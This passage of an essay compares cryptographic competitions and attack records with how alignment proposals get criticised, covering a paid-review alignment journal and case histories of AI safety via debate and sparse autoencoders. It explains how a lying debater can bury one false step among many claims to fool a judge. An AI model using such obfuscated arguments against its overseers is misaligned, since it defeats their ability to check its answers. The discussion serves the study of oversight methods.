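An attack can take years to develop because each idea depends on the one before. Bernstein thinks a simpler explanation for the delay is that few experts are both able and willing to do public security analysis, and they have to divide their time among a huge number of proposals. A competition may draw cryptanalysts from other work, but it also produces schemes that would not otherwise exist, so he thinks it is far from clear that a scheme in a competition gets more analysis per year than one outside it.

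Supporters of competitions can answer that a crowd working on one topic may reach breakthroughs that scattered individuals would not. Bernstein accepts that this is possible, but the crowd's members might just as easily duplicate one another's work. Later rounds should help, since the same people have fewer schemes to attack, but NIST allowed only nine months for comments on the five AES finalists.

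Experts from the European project NESSIE complained at the time that the effort to evaluate those finalists had been very limited compared with the 17 person-years IBM spent on DES in the 1970s. Matching IBM's effort on each of the five would have taken 85 person-years, or about 113 people working full time for the nine months. Doing the same for all 69 post-quantum entries during the 13-month first round would have taken nearly 1,100 people, about two-thirds of the IACR's membership in 2013.

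Many entries can be broken with far less work than the 17 person-years IBM spent on DES. Bernstein and Lange published an attack on HK17 that took about 2^16 simple computations, in the same year that NIST posted the entries. IBM designed DES, so its figure is a better guide to what careful designers might spend on their own scheme than to what outsiders can offer. For a sense of scale in alignment, 17 person-years for each of Arb Research's 73 agendas would come to about 1,240 person-years, or about two years' work for all 600 of McAleese's technical FTEs.

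Organisers can make the shortage worse by directing attention to the wrong entries. In the second phase of eSTREAM, a European contest for fast ciphers, the organisers marked 10 of the 27 remaining entries as the focus and particularly encouraged more analysis of those. F-FCSR was not one of the 10, but it became one of the eight winners. Cryptanalysts then broke it with a very efficient attack, and the organisers removed it from the list of winners five months after announcing the list.

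CAESAR went better. Bernstein planned four years of analysis after the submission deadline, then added a year when cryptanalysts and designers asked for more time. He recruited 17 experienced cryptographers to choose the winners but did not require them to publish their own analyses, because he thought that would discourage people from joining. In the 59 months after the selection, nobody publicly reported a problem with the winning ciphers. Bernstein points out that this does not guarantee the ciphers are secure, since the time may have been too short to find the best attacks.

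### The chance of choosing a breakable winner

Bernstein uses a simple model to estimate how often a competition picks a scheme that someone will later break. Let p(M) be the probability that somebody publishes a break within M months of a scheme's proposal, and let p(∞) be its limit as M grows. He assumes, optimistically, that the public eventually finds every attack a real attacker would find, so p(∞) is the probability that a scheme is breakable at all. He also assumes that schemes fail independently.

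Suppose the organisers wait 36 months and then choose at random among the schemes that nobody has broken. A scheme has probability 1 − p(36) of lasting that long, and probability p(∞) − p(36) of lasting that long and still being breakable. The probability that the winner is breakable is therefore

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)).

Bernstein imagines 1,000 proposals, of which cryptanalysts break 100 within 36 months and another 10 between 36 and 180 months. At 36 months, 900 schemes remain and at least 10 of them are breakable, since more may be broken after 180 months. The winner therefore has at least a 10/900, or 1.1%, chance of being breakable. Bernstein asks whether it makes sense for designers to take great care to avoid a 2^-64 chance that a user ends up with a weak key while not obviously worrying about a 1% chance that the whole cipher is weak.

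The numbers in the example are invented, but his post-quantum data allow a rough version with real ones. Attackers had broken 30 or 31 of the 69 entries by 36 months, depending on whether the attack on NTS-KEM, which appeared at about that time, is included. They broke two or three more by November 2023. An entry chosen at random from those unbroken at 36 months therefore had at least a 5 to 8% chance of being breakable. That is several times the figure in the example, after only six years instead of 15.

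If an organiser had stopped after the 13-month first round, the same calculation would give 12 out of 48, or 25%. Two more years of attacks thus removed most of the schemes that were going to fail, though those that survived to 36 months have also had less time to fail since. This is the best evidence in the record that more scrutiny is worthwhile. It also means that a year without a break is fairly weak evidence that a scheme is secure.

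Bernstein then divides the proposals into faster and slower ones. If a third of the faster schemes are broken within 36 months and a competition has 10 of them, the chance that all 10 are broken is about 1 in 59,000. A competition that picks the fastest survivor will therefore nearly always pick from the faster group. If faster schemes are also more likely to fail late, as Bernstein suspects, choosing the fastest survivor is riskier than choosing one at random. He says testing this would take more data.

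### Secret attacks and unexamined schemes

Some attackers never publish. The team that designed DES knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method for attacking ciphers, before academics published it. In 2012, investigators found that malware called Flame had been exploiting weaknesses in MD5 since at least 2010, using a previously unknown variant of the public attack. They thought it reasonable to assume that Flame's creators had developed the variant before the public attack appeared. Counts of published breaks may therefore understate how many schemes someone can already attack.

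An organisation can also take part in a contest while wanting the winner to have a weakness. According to an internal history by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, officials working on DES in the 1970s considered whether a standard could resist everything except massive brute force and still be "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature". They tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. The NSA had skilled cryptanalysts examining DES, but outsiders could not rely on them to report what they found.

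Competitions also record almost no failed attacks. If a cryptanalyst spends a year on a scheme without making progress, that is good evidence that the scheme is strong, but Bernstein's tables would be the same if the cryptanalyst had never tried. One published model assumes that every scheme is breakable and that the chance of finding an attack rises with the time people spend searching. Bernstein objects that the model is hard to test, because its supporters can count every break as confirmation and explain every unbroken scheme by too little searching. Records of how long people had searched would make such a model more useful.

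A scheme can go through a public contest with hardly any attention, as EMBLEM did. Bernstein found only one comment to NIST specifically about it, on a discrepancy in its code, and he thinks the lack of comments is why the other list of attacks left it out. He counts it as broken only because his estimate for general attacks on lattice schemes puts its security slightly below the minimum. Of the 20 unbroken schemes that NIST dropped in 2019, 18 still had no known break in November 2023. Cryptanalysts may have tried hard to break them, or may have moved on to the schemes that could still win.

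## What published breaks and refutations earn their authors

Cryptographers who break a published cipher can expect a conference paper, some reputation and occasionally a cash prize. The prizes are the easiest of these rewards to trace because sponsors have to announce the terms in advance.

### Cash prizes

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key ciphers. In such a cipher, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can read it. Their cipher relied on the difficulty of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Suppose the receiver's secret list is 2, 3, 7 and 14, where each number is larger than the sum of those before it. She multiplies each by 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 30, which gives the public list 14, 21, 19 and 8. To send her the bits 1011, someone adds the first,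 third and fourth public numbers and transmits the total, 41. She multiplies 41 by 13, which undoes the multiplication by 7, and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 30, which is 23. Only 2, 7 and 14 add up to 23, so the message is 1011. An eavesdropper sees the public list and the 41. With four numbers he can try every combination, but with a hundred he would have about 2^100 to try.

Merkle offered $100 to anyone who could break the basic version, and Adi Shamir collected it in 1982. Shamir had helped design RSA, a rival public-key cipher, and he and his colleagues had a standing offer of $100 to anyone who could crack it. One of them, Leonard Adleman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money was not the point: "it's like getting the ear of a bull." Merkle also offered $1,000 for breaking a stronger version that disguises the secret list several times, and Ernest Brickell won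 it in 1984.

Forty years later the sums were larger. Costello (2021), a Microsoft researcher who helped design SIKE, presented two challenges worth $55,000 in total and urged the designers of other schemes to set similar ones. Each of his challenges was a miniature version of SIKE that, by the designers' own analysis, should take far fewer than 2^64 operations to break. Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto solved the smaller challenge. According to Microsoft's challenge page (2021), Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru claimed the $50,000 for the larger one on 22 July 2022. Communications of the ACM reported that the two researchers, who worked at KU Leuven in Belgium, also used their method to break SIKE itself in about 62 minutes on a single processor core.

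Microsoft did not need a jury because it could check each solution against a published fingerprint of the correct answer. Entrants also had to describe their algorithm and the computing resources they had used, so nobody could collect the prize and keep the method secret. It would be much harder to write such terms for a refutation of debate. A sponsor would first have to choose how often a human judge must be right, then appoint people to decide whether an experiment had tested the method fairly.

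Prizes can also reward progress that falls short of a break. In May 2023 TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, opened a year-long contest on the McEliece cipher, with problems of increasing difficulty. Judges awarded one of the four prizes for the best theoretical work on recovering keys. Two others went to the people who solved the hardest instances in their tracks. Nobody won the fourth, and TII said it had expected that problem to remain unsolved.

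Even the $50,000 SIKE prize would pay one junior researcher for about a year, and nobody could plan on winning it. Prizes this small are unlikely to explain why people spend years learning to attack ciphers.

### Papers, awards and jobs

Eli Biham and Shamir presented differential cryptanalysis at the Crypto conference in 1990. The technique tracks how a chosen difference between two messages changes as the cipher encrypts them. Their first attack beat brute force only on reduced versions of the Data Encryption Standard. In 1992 they extended the attack to the full cipher, but it needed about 2^47 messages chosen by the attacker, so it threatened no real user. Cryptographers valued the technique because it worked on many other ciphers. Biham did the early work as Shamir's doctoral student and later became a professor at the Technion in Israel. IBM's designers had known of the technique earlier,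 but Biham and Shamir, who published it, got the academic credit.

Ward Beullens presented his attack on Rainbow, "Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop", at Crypto in 2022. He is also one of the designers of MAYO, which was still in NIST's signature contest in 2026, so he had a professional interest in the kind of mathematics he had attacked. Castryck and Decru presented their attack on SIKE at Eurocrypt in 2023 and received the best paper award. By then, SIKE's designers had posted a notice that the scheme was insecure and should not be used.

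In The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*, cryptographer Jonathan Katz called it "perhaps a bit concerning" that Rainbow and SIKE had both reached the third round of NIST's process and then been broken on ordinary computers within six months of each other. Both attacks became famous because the schemes had advanced so far. An attack on a scheme that NIST had already dropped would have required similar skill, but fewer people would have noticed.

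The attacks on DES, Rainbow and SIKE are among the most celebrated of their kind, so they are weak evidence of what an average attacker earns. In 2023, a cryptographer found flaws in new signature schemes within two days of their release and got a mailing-list discussion in return. That adds little to a CV, but the NIST staff who had to decide which schemes to keep read the list, so an informal comment there could end a scheme's chances without first becoming a paper.

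### Failed attacks and fragile designs

The same system gives little to people who try to break a cipher and fail. Microsoft's larger SIKE prize went unclaimed for more than a year, and anyone who tried and failed in that time won nothing. A user who took the unclaimed prize as evidence that SIKE was secure would have been wrong. A list of failed methods would help other attackers, but a conference that accepts one paper in five has little reason to choose it over a break.

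Bernstein also objects to the incentives on the design side. He argues that academics are paid for papers, so they benefit from a steady run of broken schemes but not from extra caution. Between 1982 and 1984, for example, cryptanalysts presented at least seven papers about attacks on the knapsack cipher or its variants, five of them at Crypto. A cipher with a very large security margin would have given them much less to write about, and its designers would have had to present something slower than competing ciphers.

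Bernstein finds the same pressure in papers about speed. A 2020 study compared post-quantum signature schemes for securing web connections, on the premise that hundreds of extra milliseconds per connection would be unacceptable. The source for that premise was a press release in which Akamai, a company that delivers web pages for retailers, said that a 100-millisecond delay could cut sales by up to 7%. In Akamai's data, Bernstein found that about 12% of desktop visits led to a sale when pages loaded in 1.8 seconds, against 6% when they took 4 seconds. But the share was also about 6% when pages loaded in 1.1 seconds, so the same reasoning would imply that slowing those pages down increases sales. He thinks the contents of the pages could explain the whole pattern.

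Bernstein then worked out how much time the signatures take. Software existed for every scheme in the study that could sign in under 20 milliseconds and verify in under 5, and a common network connection could carry four of the largest keys and signatures in another 20 milliseconds. Users would probably never notice the difference, which would leave little reason to publish a detailed comparison. Bernstein concludes that the researchers had an incentive to make speed look more important than it was. He admits he has the same incentive, since much of his own research is on making software faster.

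If speed gets papers published, and faster schemes are more likely to be weak, as Bernstein suspects, then academic credit helps produce some of the schemes that attackers later break. When one is broken, cryptographers advise people to stop using it but don't change how they choose schemes. This argument is hard to test because nobody knows what cryptographers would have designed under different incentives. Academic credit also rewarded the attacks that removed nearly half of NIST's 69 post-quantum entries. In machine learning, a new method earns its authors a paper, but refuting it often does not.

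### Contested papers in machine learning

Much of the alignment research that is peer reviewed goes through the large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proposed that these conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Its case begins with prominent papers that other researchers had publicly contested.

One example from alignment concerns a formula in a 2020 OpenAI paper. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* was an early demonstration of how to train a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A simpler way to use such judgements is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a second model, trained to predict people's ratings, picks the one with the highest predicted score. KL divergence measures how far this picking shifts the model from its original behaviour. The paper gave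 an exact formula for it, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.64 when n is 4. Other researchers later showed that the formula gives only an upper bound. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, picking the best of four changes nothing, so the true KL divergence is 0.

By then researchers had used the formula to study what happens when a model is optimised too hard for high predicted ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked whether the correct value would change the results of those studies. It may make no difference. In cryptography, an error like this in a security estimate would immediately prompt someone to recalculate, because the estimate determines whether the scheme meets its target.

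Two other examples had won an outstanding paper award at ICML. The 2022 paper claimed that a technique for condensing training data also protected the privacy of the people in the data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that the method was no more private than a naive baseline, that a standard method beat it, and that the proof assumed something stronger than the result it was supposed to establish. The 2023 paper presented a way to train models without tuning the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Francesco Orabona replied that the core result was eight years old and that stronger guarantees already existed.

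In a fourth example, from neuroscience, researchers claimed in one *Nature* paper and two prominent NeurIPS papers that artificial networks trained to keep track of their own position spontaneously develop patterns of activity like those in mammals' brains. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that the task did not produce the patterns, and that the original researchers had built them in through subtle design choices.

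The last case involves no mistake. Another *Nature* paper and several conference papers predicted that AI models would degrade quickly when trained on text and images made by earlier models. Their experiments trained each new model only on the previous model's output. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to throwing away the internet and training GPT-5 only on GPT-4's output. When other researchers mixed real data with the synthetic data, the models degraded little or not at all.

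In three of the five cases, the refutation and the proposal for a refutations track share at least one author. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience because little peer-reviewed evidence exists, and that each story probably has another side. The cases show that serious disputes about celebrated papers occur, but not how common they are or how often the critic is right.

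Machine learning conferences have given some of their highest awards to critics. In 2018, ICML gave a best paper award to Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner, who had defeated most of a group of recently accepted defences against inputs designed to fool image classifiers. Wagner was already known partly for his work as a cryptanalyst. In 2021, NeurIPS honoured Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, who had re-examined at least 16 prominent papers on reinforcement learning and concluded that many of the reported improvements were not real. In 2023, it honoured Schaeffer and two of his co-authors, who argued that apparently sudden jumps in the abilities of language models came from the way researchers scored the models.

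Each of these papers corrected many others and gave readers a method or a lesson they could apply elsewhere. A critic who finds one mistake in one paper has a weaker claim to an award. Keller Jordan, for example, found that a new training algorithm had been compared with a badly tuned version of the standard one. He said publicly that the research community would not value a paper about this, and he documented the finding only on Twitter. Most of the criticism that alignment proposals need is probably closer in size to Jordan's correction than to Agarwal's survey.

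### Where critics publish now, and the proposed track

Journals can retract a paper or print an erratum, but the big machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove an accepted paper, and no way to attach a correction to one. They also cannot make authors withdraw a paper, and authors rarely do, even after admitting a mistake.

Critics therefore use other channels. ICLR allows public comments on submissions through OpenReview, the website that hosts its reviews. Schaeffer used a comment there to accuse one submission's authors of deliberately leaving out evidence against their claims. The area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, rejected the submission, but the conference reversed the decision and selected the paper for special attention. Critics can also publish in a smaller peer-reviewed venue, where fewer people may see their work. The online journal Distill published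 a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples, the inputs that fool classifiers. The critique has 2% as many citations as the original.

Social media reaches more people, but Schaeffer and colleagues complain that the size of an author's following can sway a debate there more than the merits of the argument. They also think the criticized authors have an unfair advantage. Their paper has passed peer review and the criticism has not, so they can deny it and wait for people to lose interest. A false accusation on social media can also damage somebody whose work was sound. A cryptanalyst seldom has these problems, because other people can run the attack.

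Some disputes are almost impossible for a newcomer to follow. The 2014 paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a way to represent documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors later said publicly that he could not reproduce results the other had obtained. A reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

Under the proposal, conferences would review refutations like any other paper and give their authors the same kind of credit. Researchers could criticise other people's papers or their own. The criticised paper's authors would take part in the review, which should catch unfair accusations. Schaeffer and colleagues expect the conferences to start with a pilot, and they include a sample submission that re-examines a paper ICLR had chosen for an oral presentation in 2025.

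They considered calling it a "reproducibility" track but decided that the word was too narrow. Researchers can often reproduce a result exactly and still dispute its interpretation, as happened with the predictions that models trained on synthetic data would degrade. Similarly, in alignment, somebody who reran the 2018 debate experiment with images of digits would probably get much the same numbers, but could still doubt that they are evidence about debates between much more capable systems.

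Schaeffer and colleagues argue that better initial review is not a sufficient alternative to a refutations track, because reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, whereas finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters takes much longer. There are also too few reviewers. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, about 18 times as many as Crypto, Eurocrypt and Asiacrypt together receive in a year, and NeurIPS submissions had grown tenfold in less than a decade. Under a refutations track, a critic could work on a paper for as long as necessary and submit the refutation to a later conference.

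The answer is reasonable, but a refutations track would draw on the same overworked reviewers. Critics would also still face their main difficulty, which is finding time to check somebody else's work before they know whether the result will be worth a paper. A critic who finds that the original was right is in the same position as a cryptanalyst whose attack has failed.

Other proposals would help critics indirectly. A second paper titled *Position*, from ICML, argues that conferences should check papers only for correctness, publish all the sound ones, and then use community ratings to choose which to present. A small but correct refutation would then be publishable even if few people found it exciting. The paper also recommends an optional track in which reviewers give their names and the conference releases all the review data.

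Publishing more refutations may not be enough to change what people read. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reported in 2021 that papers in psychology, economics and general science journals that failed to replicate were cited more than papers that replicated. The gap did not shrink after the failed replication appeared, and only 12% of later citations to the failed findings mentioned it. These are social science papers, and machine learning researchers can often rerun an experiment more easily. But the finding suggests that authors lose few citations when somebody refutes them, whereas a broken cipher loses its users much faster.

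### A journal that pays reviewers

The Alignment Journal is a more direct attempt to buy scrutiny for alignment research. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, think existing venues all fail in different ways. Traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the subject. Machine learning conferences favour short-term performance gains, and workshops filter papers poorly. Forums are fast, and a few posts attract deep scrutiny, but most get no expert review. Universities regard forum comments as informal, so the experts who write them usually get nothing for their time.

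The journal plans to pay reviewers, most likely between $500 and $2,000 per review. Under a draft schedule, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double that if the review is excellent, another $100 for each week it arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper delivered within three weeks would earn $600. An excellent one within two weeks, with the summary, would earn $1,500. The editors expect to spend about $3,000 on each paper, which would add between 1.5% and 6% to the $50,000 to $200,000 they estimate it costs to produce a typical research paper in the United States.

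A simpler version of paid review was tried on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, an alignment conference held in 2025. Reviewers could earn $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 more for the summary, and the cost came to about $850 a paper. The first reviews arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow. Payment may also need to depend on the later discussion, though the conference deadline could explain the difference.

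Paid reviewers may suspect that editors pay more for favourable reviews or pay their friends more. Many government employees cannot accept payment, probably including staff at UK AISI, which employs some of the people best placed to review alignment work. The journal plans to let them send the fee to a charity instead, which its editors admit is a weaker incentive.

The editors think researchers should spend up to a quarter of their working hours reviewing, and that it would be bad if anyone stopped doing research to review full time, presumably because reviewers need to keep up with the field. But a quarter of someone's time, divided among several papers, is far less than attackers have given to the best-studied ciphers. A reviewer can check the proofs in a 20-page paper and look for missing assumptions, but is unlikely to spend months trying to construct a counterexample.

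### What readers learn from the reviews

Most journals reduce a review to a decision to accept or reject. The Alignment Journal plans to publish a "reviewer abstract" beside the authors' own, in which a reviewer summarises the paper, describes its weaknesses and says who should read it. Reviewers are anonymous during the review, but once the journal accepts a paper it publishes the reviewers' names by default, and they can sign the abstract.

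The examples from ODYSSEY are more candid than most abstracts. Daniel Herrmann reviewed a paper by Abram Demski on when a certain kind of decision-maker would choose to modify itself. He warned that the theorems depend on strong assumptions and that anyone hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". He also pointed out that the framework suits the theory Demski favours better than the alternatives, as Demski himself had said. An anonymous reviewer called another paper's main result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. The editors had worried that authors and reviewers would quarrel over the wording, but few did.

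Authors can, however, block a reviewer abstract by withdrawing the paper if they cannot accept the abstract and the editors find no compromise. The journal then publishes neither. Rejected papers get no reviewer abstract either. Since every submission must already be available as a preprint, a badly flawed paper could stay in circulation while the fullest account of its flaws stayed in the editors' files. Under the tentative plan, reviewers may adapt their own comments and post them publicly, but they might not, since they would earn no fee for doing so and might annoy a colleague.

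The journal is more welcoming to people who submit their own refutations. In the Alignment Journal scope statement, the editors ask for more negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts to formalise an idea that "failed for an articulable reason". The last category gives alignment theorists a place to publish careful but unsuccessful work, which cryptanalysts mostly lack. Papers also need not be strictly novel if they offer insight.

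But a submission has to make a claim that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. The editors will decline attacks on defences that don't engage with theory, and say they are unlikely for now to review work on human–AI interaction or cognitive science. In the journal's early discussions, they had no plans to accept replications of experiments. These limits would probably exclude many experiments that test debate with human judges. Negative results from a company's own experiments, such as those Google DeepMind's team reported on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding meaningful features inside a model, would need to include a more general claim.

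Unlike a forum post, a paper in the journal gives a critic with a theoretical objection a permanent identifier, a fixed version that other people can cite, and a way to show a hiring committee outside the field that experts checked the work. But he must write a full paper, post it as a preprint and wait for reviewers, and he cannot publish the same work in another journal or conference. A forum post can appear the day he finishes it, and the researchers he criticizes may answer within hours. Few critics would choose the journal for a small correction.

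*The Alignment Journal* began accepting submissions from everyone in October 2026, according to an announcement there on the 22nd (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled donor fund, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added money, and NTT Research gave support in kind. The journal's blog says reviewers will also receive an AI-generated report after they file their own.

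On the day submissions opened, the Alignment Journal's website listed four papers under review and none published. One is about panels of AI reviewers that may be misaligned, and another is about when an agent must contain a model of its surroundings. A third asks when an AI system that has passed idealised alignment training could still cause a catastrophe. The fourth is closest to the work of a dedicated critic. Its authors call it an "anti-literature review" because they focus on the limitations of 23 approaches to controlling a superintelligent AI system, including debate, Scientist AI and assistance games. Arb Research's reviewers had found little criticism of the last two.

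The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. It was still very early, and the editors can recruit reviewers as well as wait for volunteers. Two of the three had signed up for the anti-literature review, so at least some of the people looking were interested in criticism.

The editors will also have to handle criticism of their own work. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop assistance games, is one of the eight senior editors who control acceptance decisions. Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, two of the three designers of debate, sit on the advisory board, though advisers do not normally handle papers. The managing editors had not settled a conflict-of-interest policy when they first set out their plans. They have since created the role of ombudsman, an adviser who can hear complaints against the editors. NIST had a similar difficulty in a larger field, since some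 of the best attackers were also designers, but a cryptographer who disagreed with its decisions could still publish an attack that anyone could run.

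## Case histories of criticism of alignment proposals

The Alignment Journal is too new to show what happens to a proposal after someone criticises it, so the evidence has to come from older episodes. The relevant facts about each are who the critics were, who paid them, where they published, how long they took, what they showed, and what the proposers did next.

### Debate and the mistake nobody can find

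In late 2020, about two and a half years after the first paper on AI safety via debate, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a serious problem with the method. Christiano had helped invent it. Barnes was working at OpenAI at the time (Filan, 2021). Geoffrey Irving, another of the inventors, commented on their drafts.

The work in Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* began as an attempt to make debate succeed. They had people debate physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. The first judges they hired online were careless, so they introduced a short test and kept people who got all five reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

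Researchers testing debate with human debaters changed the rules whenever they found a trick that helped a liar win. For example, a liar could make a vague statement early on and later claim that it had meant whatever suited him. The researchers responded by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater who had not seen the rest of the debate. An AI system can be copied but a person cannot, so a teammate who had read only the early part stood in for the copy.

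Barnes and Christiano had no fix for one trick, which they call an obfuscated argument. In the earlier debate about how many primes there are below 2^64, Alice splits the range in half and Bob says which half contains her mistake, which works only if Bob can tell. Barnes and Christiano ask what happens with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that quick tests show is not prime, although nobody has factored it. A liar who wants to say that it has no prime factors picks some number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent who knew which one would be well on the way to factoring the number.

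They think a judge might see through this example, but they also give a recipe that works in formal logic for any false claim F. The liar chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. He can defend each assertion in the same way with a new statement, and after ten rounds he has 1,024 small claims, exactly one of them false. A judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. After 20 rounds the chance is about one in a million.

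The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, but so will nearly every step in the dishonest one.

The 2018 theorem avoided this difficulty because its players had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic players, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check without clever guidance or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. In the theorem's terms, the class of problems that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly the problems where a debater can write out the whole proof for a judge to check.

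Irving and others had raised this possibility in theory years earlier. The new finding was that people could construct such arguments in ordinary English, about icebergs and balls on strings, and that the results looked much like honest arguments. The evidence is fairly thin. It comes from a small set of physics questions, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". Still, the problem shaped much of the later work on debate, but Arb Research's list of critiques omits it. A count of listed critiques can therefore miss serious criticism that comes from a proposal's supporters.

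### The prover-estimator reply

Four and a half years later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed new rules. Irving was by then at UK AISI and the other two were at Google DeepMind. The three had earlier avoided the problem by making debaters write out their entire argument, but this gave up the main attraction of debate, that the judge looks at only a small part of the argument.

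In the new version, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the mistake. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses if she was wrong.

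Suppose Alice offers four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 75%. Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low. Three times out of four the subclaim is true and she gains 0.25. Otherwise she loses 0.75. Her average gain is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0, so she no longer gains anything by hiding the mistake from everybody. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with comparable computing power whose probabilities she cannot, on average, tell from the truth.

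An honest Alice must also be able to beat a lying Bob, which requires a further assumption. If a true claim depends on 100 correct steps, Bob can insist that exactly one step is wrong and that he has no idea which. He then rates each step 99% likely to be true and the whole claim certainly false. His probability for each step is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can find little wrong with any of them.

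Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, which they measure with a number ρ. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim must be wrong with probability at most ρε. The 100-step argument has a ρ of 100. Their example of a more stable argument concludes that most studies support a drug because two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check them instead.

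If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may fail to win, but a dishonest one still cannot expect to win. The stability assumption therefore limits how useful the method is, but they say it does not affect safety. The exception is when an argument is made stable by collecting many independent pieces of evidence and combining them by vote. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the rules do not check.

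The reply rests on some other assumptions too:

- Alice must be able to answer all the subclaims she makes when she is being honest.
- Bob must know roughly what Alice knows. Irving told one reader that if Alice were a much stronger model, she could probably find arguments that Bob had no defence against.
- The number of subclaims at each step must stay small. The computing power that the theorem allows Bob includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.
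- The judge must not be systematically biased. Irving called this "a big issue", and the experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that he was right to worry.

In return, critics get something closer to a security claim than most alignment proposals offer. If the assumptions hold and training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with a stated probability. If training fails, her average reward falls below a known threshold, so developers could in principle detect the failure.

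When critics find an error in a theorem, everyone can agree that it is an error. According to a footnote in the July 2026 version, three people found and fixed an error in the main theorem after the first version appeared, and they are now co-authors. The acknowledgements list a Coefficient Giving grant for one author and an institute funded by the National Science Foundation for another. Of the five cases, this is the closest to a cryptographic break. The critics got a publication, and nobody had to run an experiment to settle who was right.

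Barnes raised a different objection in the comments on a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She praised the technical work but thought it should not much change anybody's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. As far as she could see, the new rules did not solve the examples in her original post. She had always thought the difficulty was getting honest but complicated arguments accepted, which is where the new proof needs stability. She also found the paper's title "a bit misleading" and believed it would change in the second version, but it has not changed.

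Irving agreed with most of this. He said experiments since 2018 had been too weak to detect the problem, so too little detailed empirical work had followed. Barnes wanted experimenters to ask whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, instead of whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Most of the experiments with human judges described earlier would not meet that standard.

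In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026), two Harvard researchers, tested the new rules on language models. They trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, as prover and estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages, with larger commercial models as the judge. They report that training did not produce truthful reasoning, and that the models ended up either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or exchanging messages that conveyed nothing.

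Guan and Hou say the failure is not merely a matter of scale, but that is hard to accept from an experiment with such a small model. They also changed the game by training the estimator to match the judges' labels, whereas in the original it is rewarded for beating the prover. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already warned that the rules as written might be too restrictive for practical training. So the result is weak evidence against the proposal. But Guan and Hou had no part in designing the method, and they published their result only a year after the first version of the proposal.

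### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team directed its most visible criticism at a tool it had spent a lot of effort building, the sparse autoencoder. A language model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number usually has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents, such as a city or a programming error. If the features are the model's real concepts, researchers could look among them for signs of deception.

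Sparse autoencoders became popular for language models in the autumn of 2023, and in 2024 the DeepMind team publicly released hundreds of them. In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues on the team published a blog post with negative results. They had tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples.

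The competitor was a linear probe, one of the simplest methods available. It multiplies each number in the raw activations by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. The team found that the probe worked almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar requests. Classifiers built on a handful of sparse autoencoder features did noticeably worse on those requests. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half of the gap.

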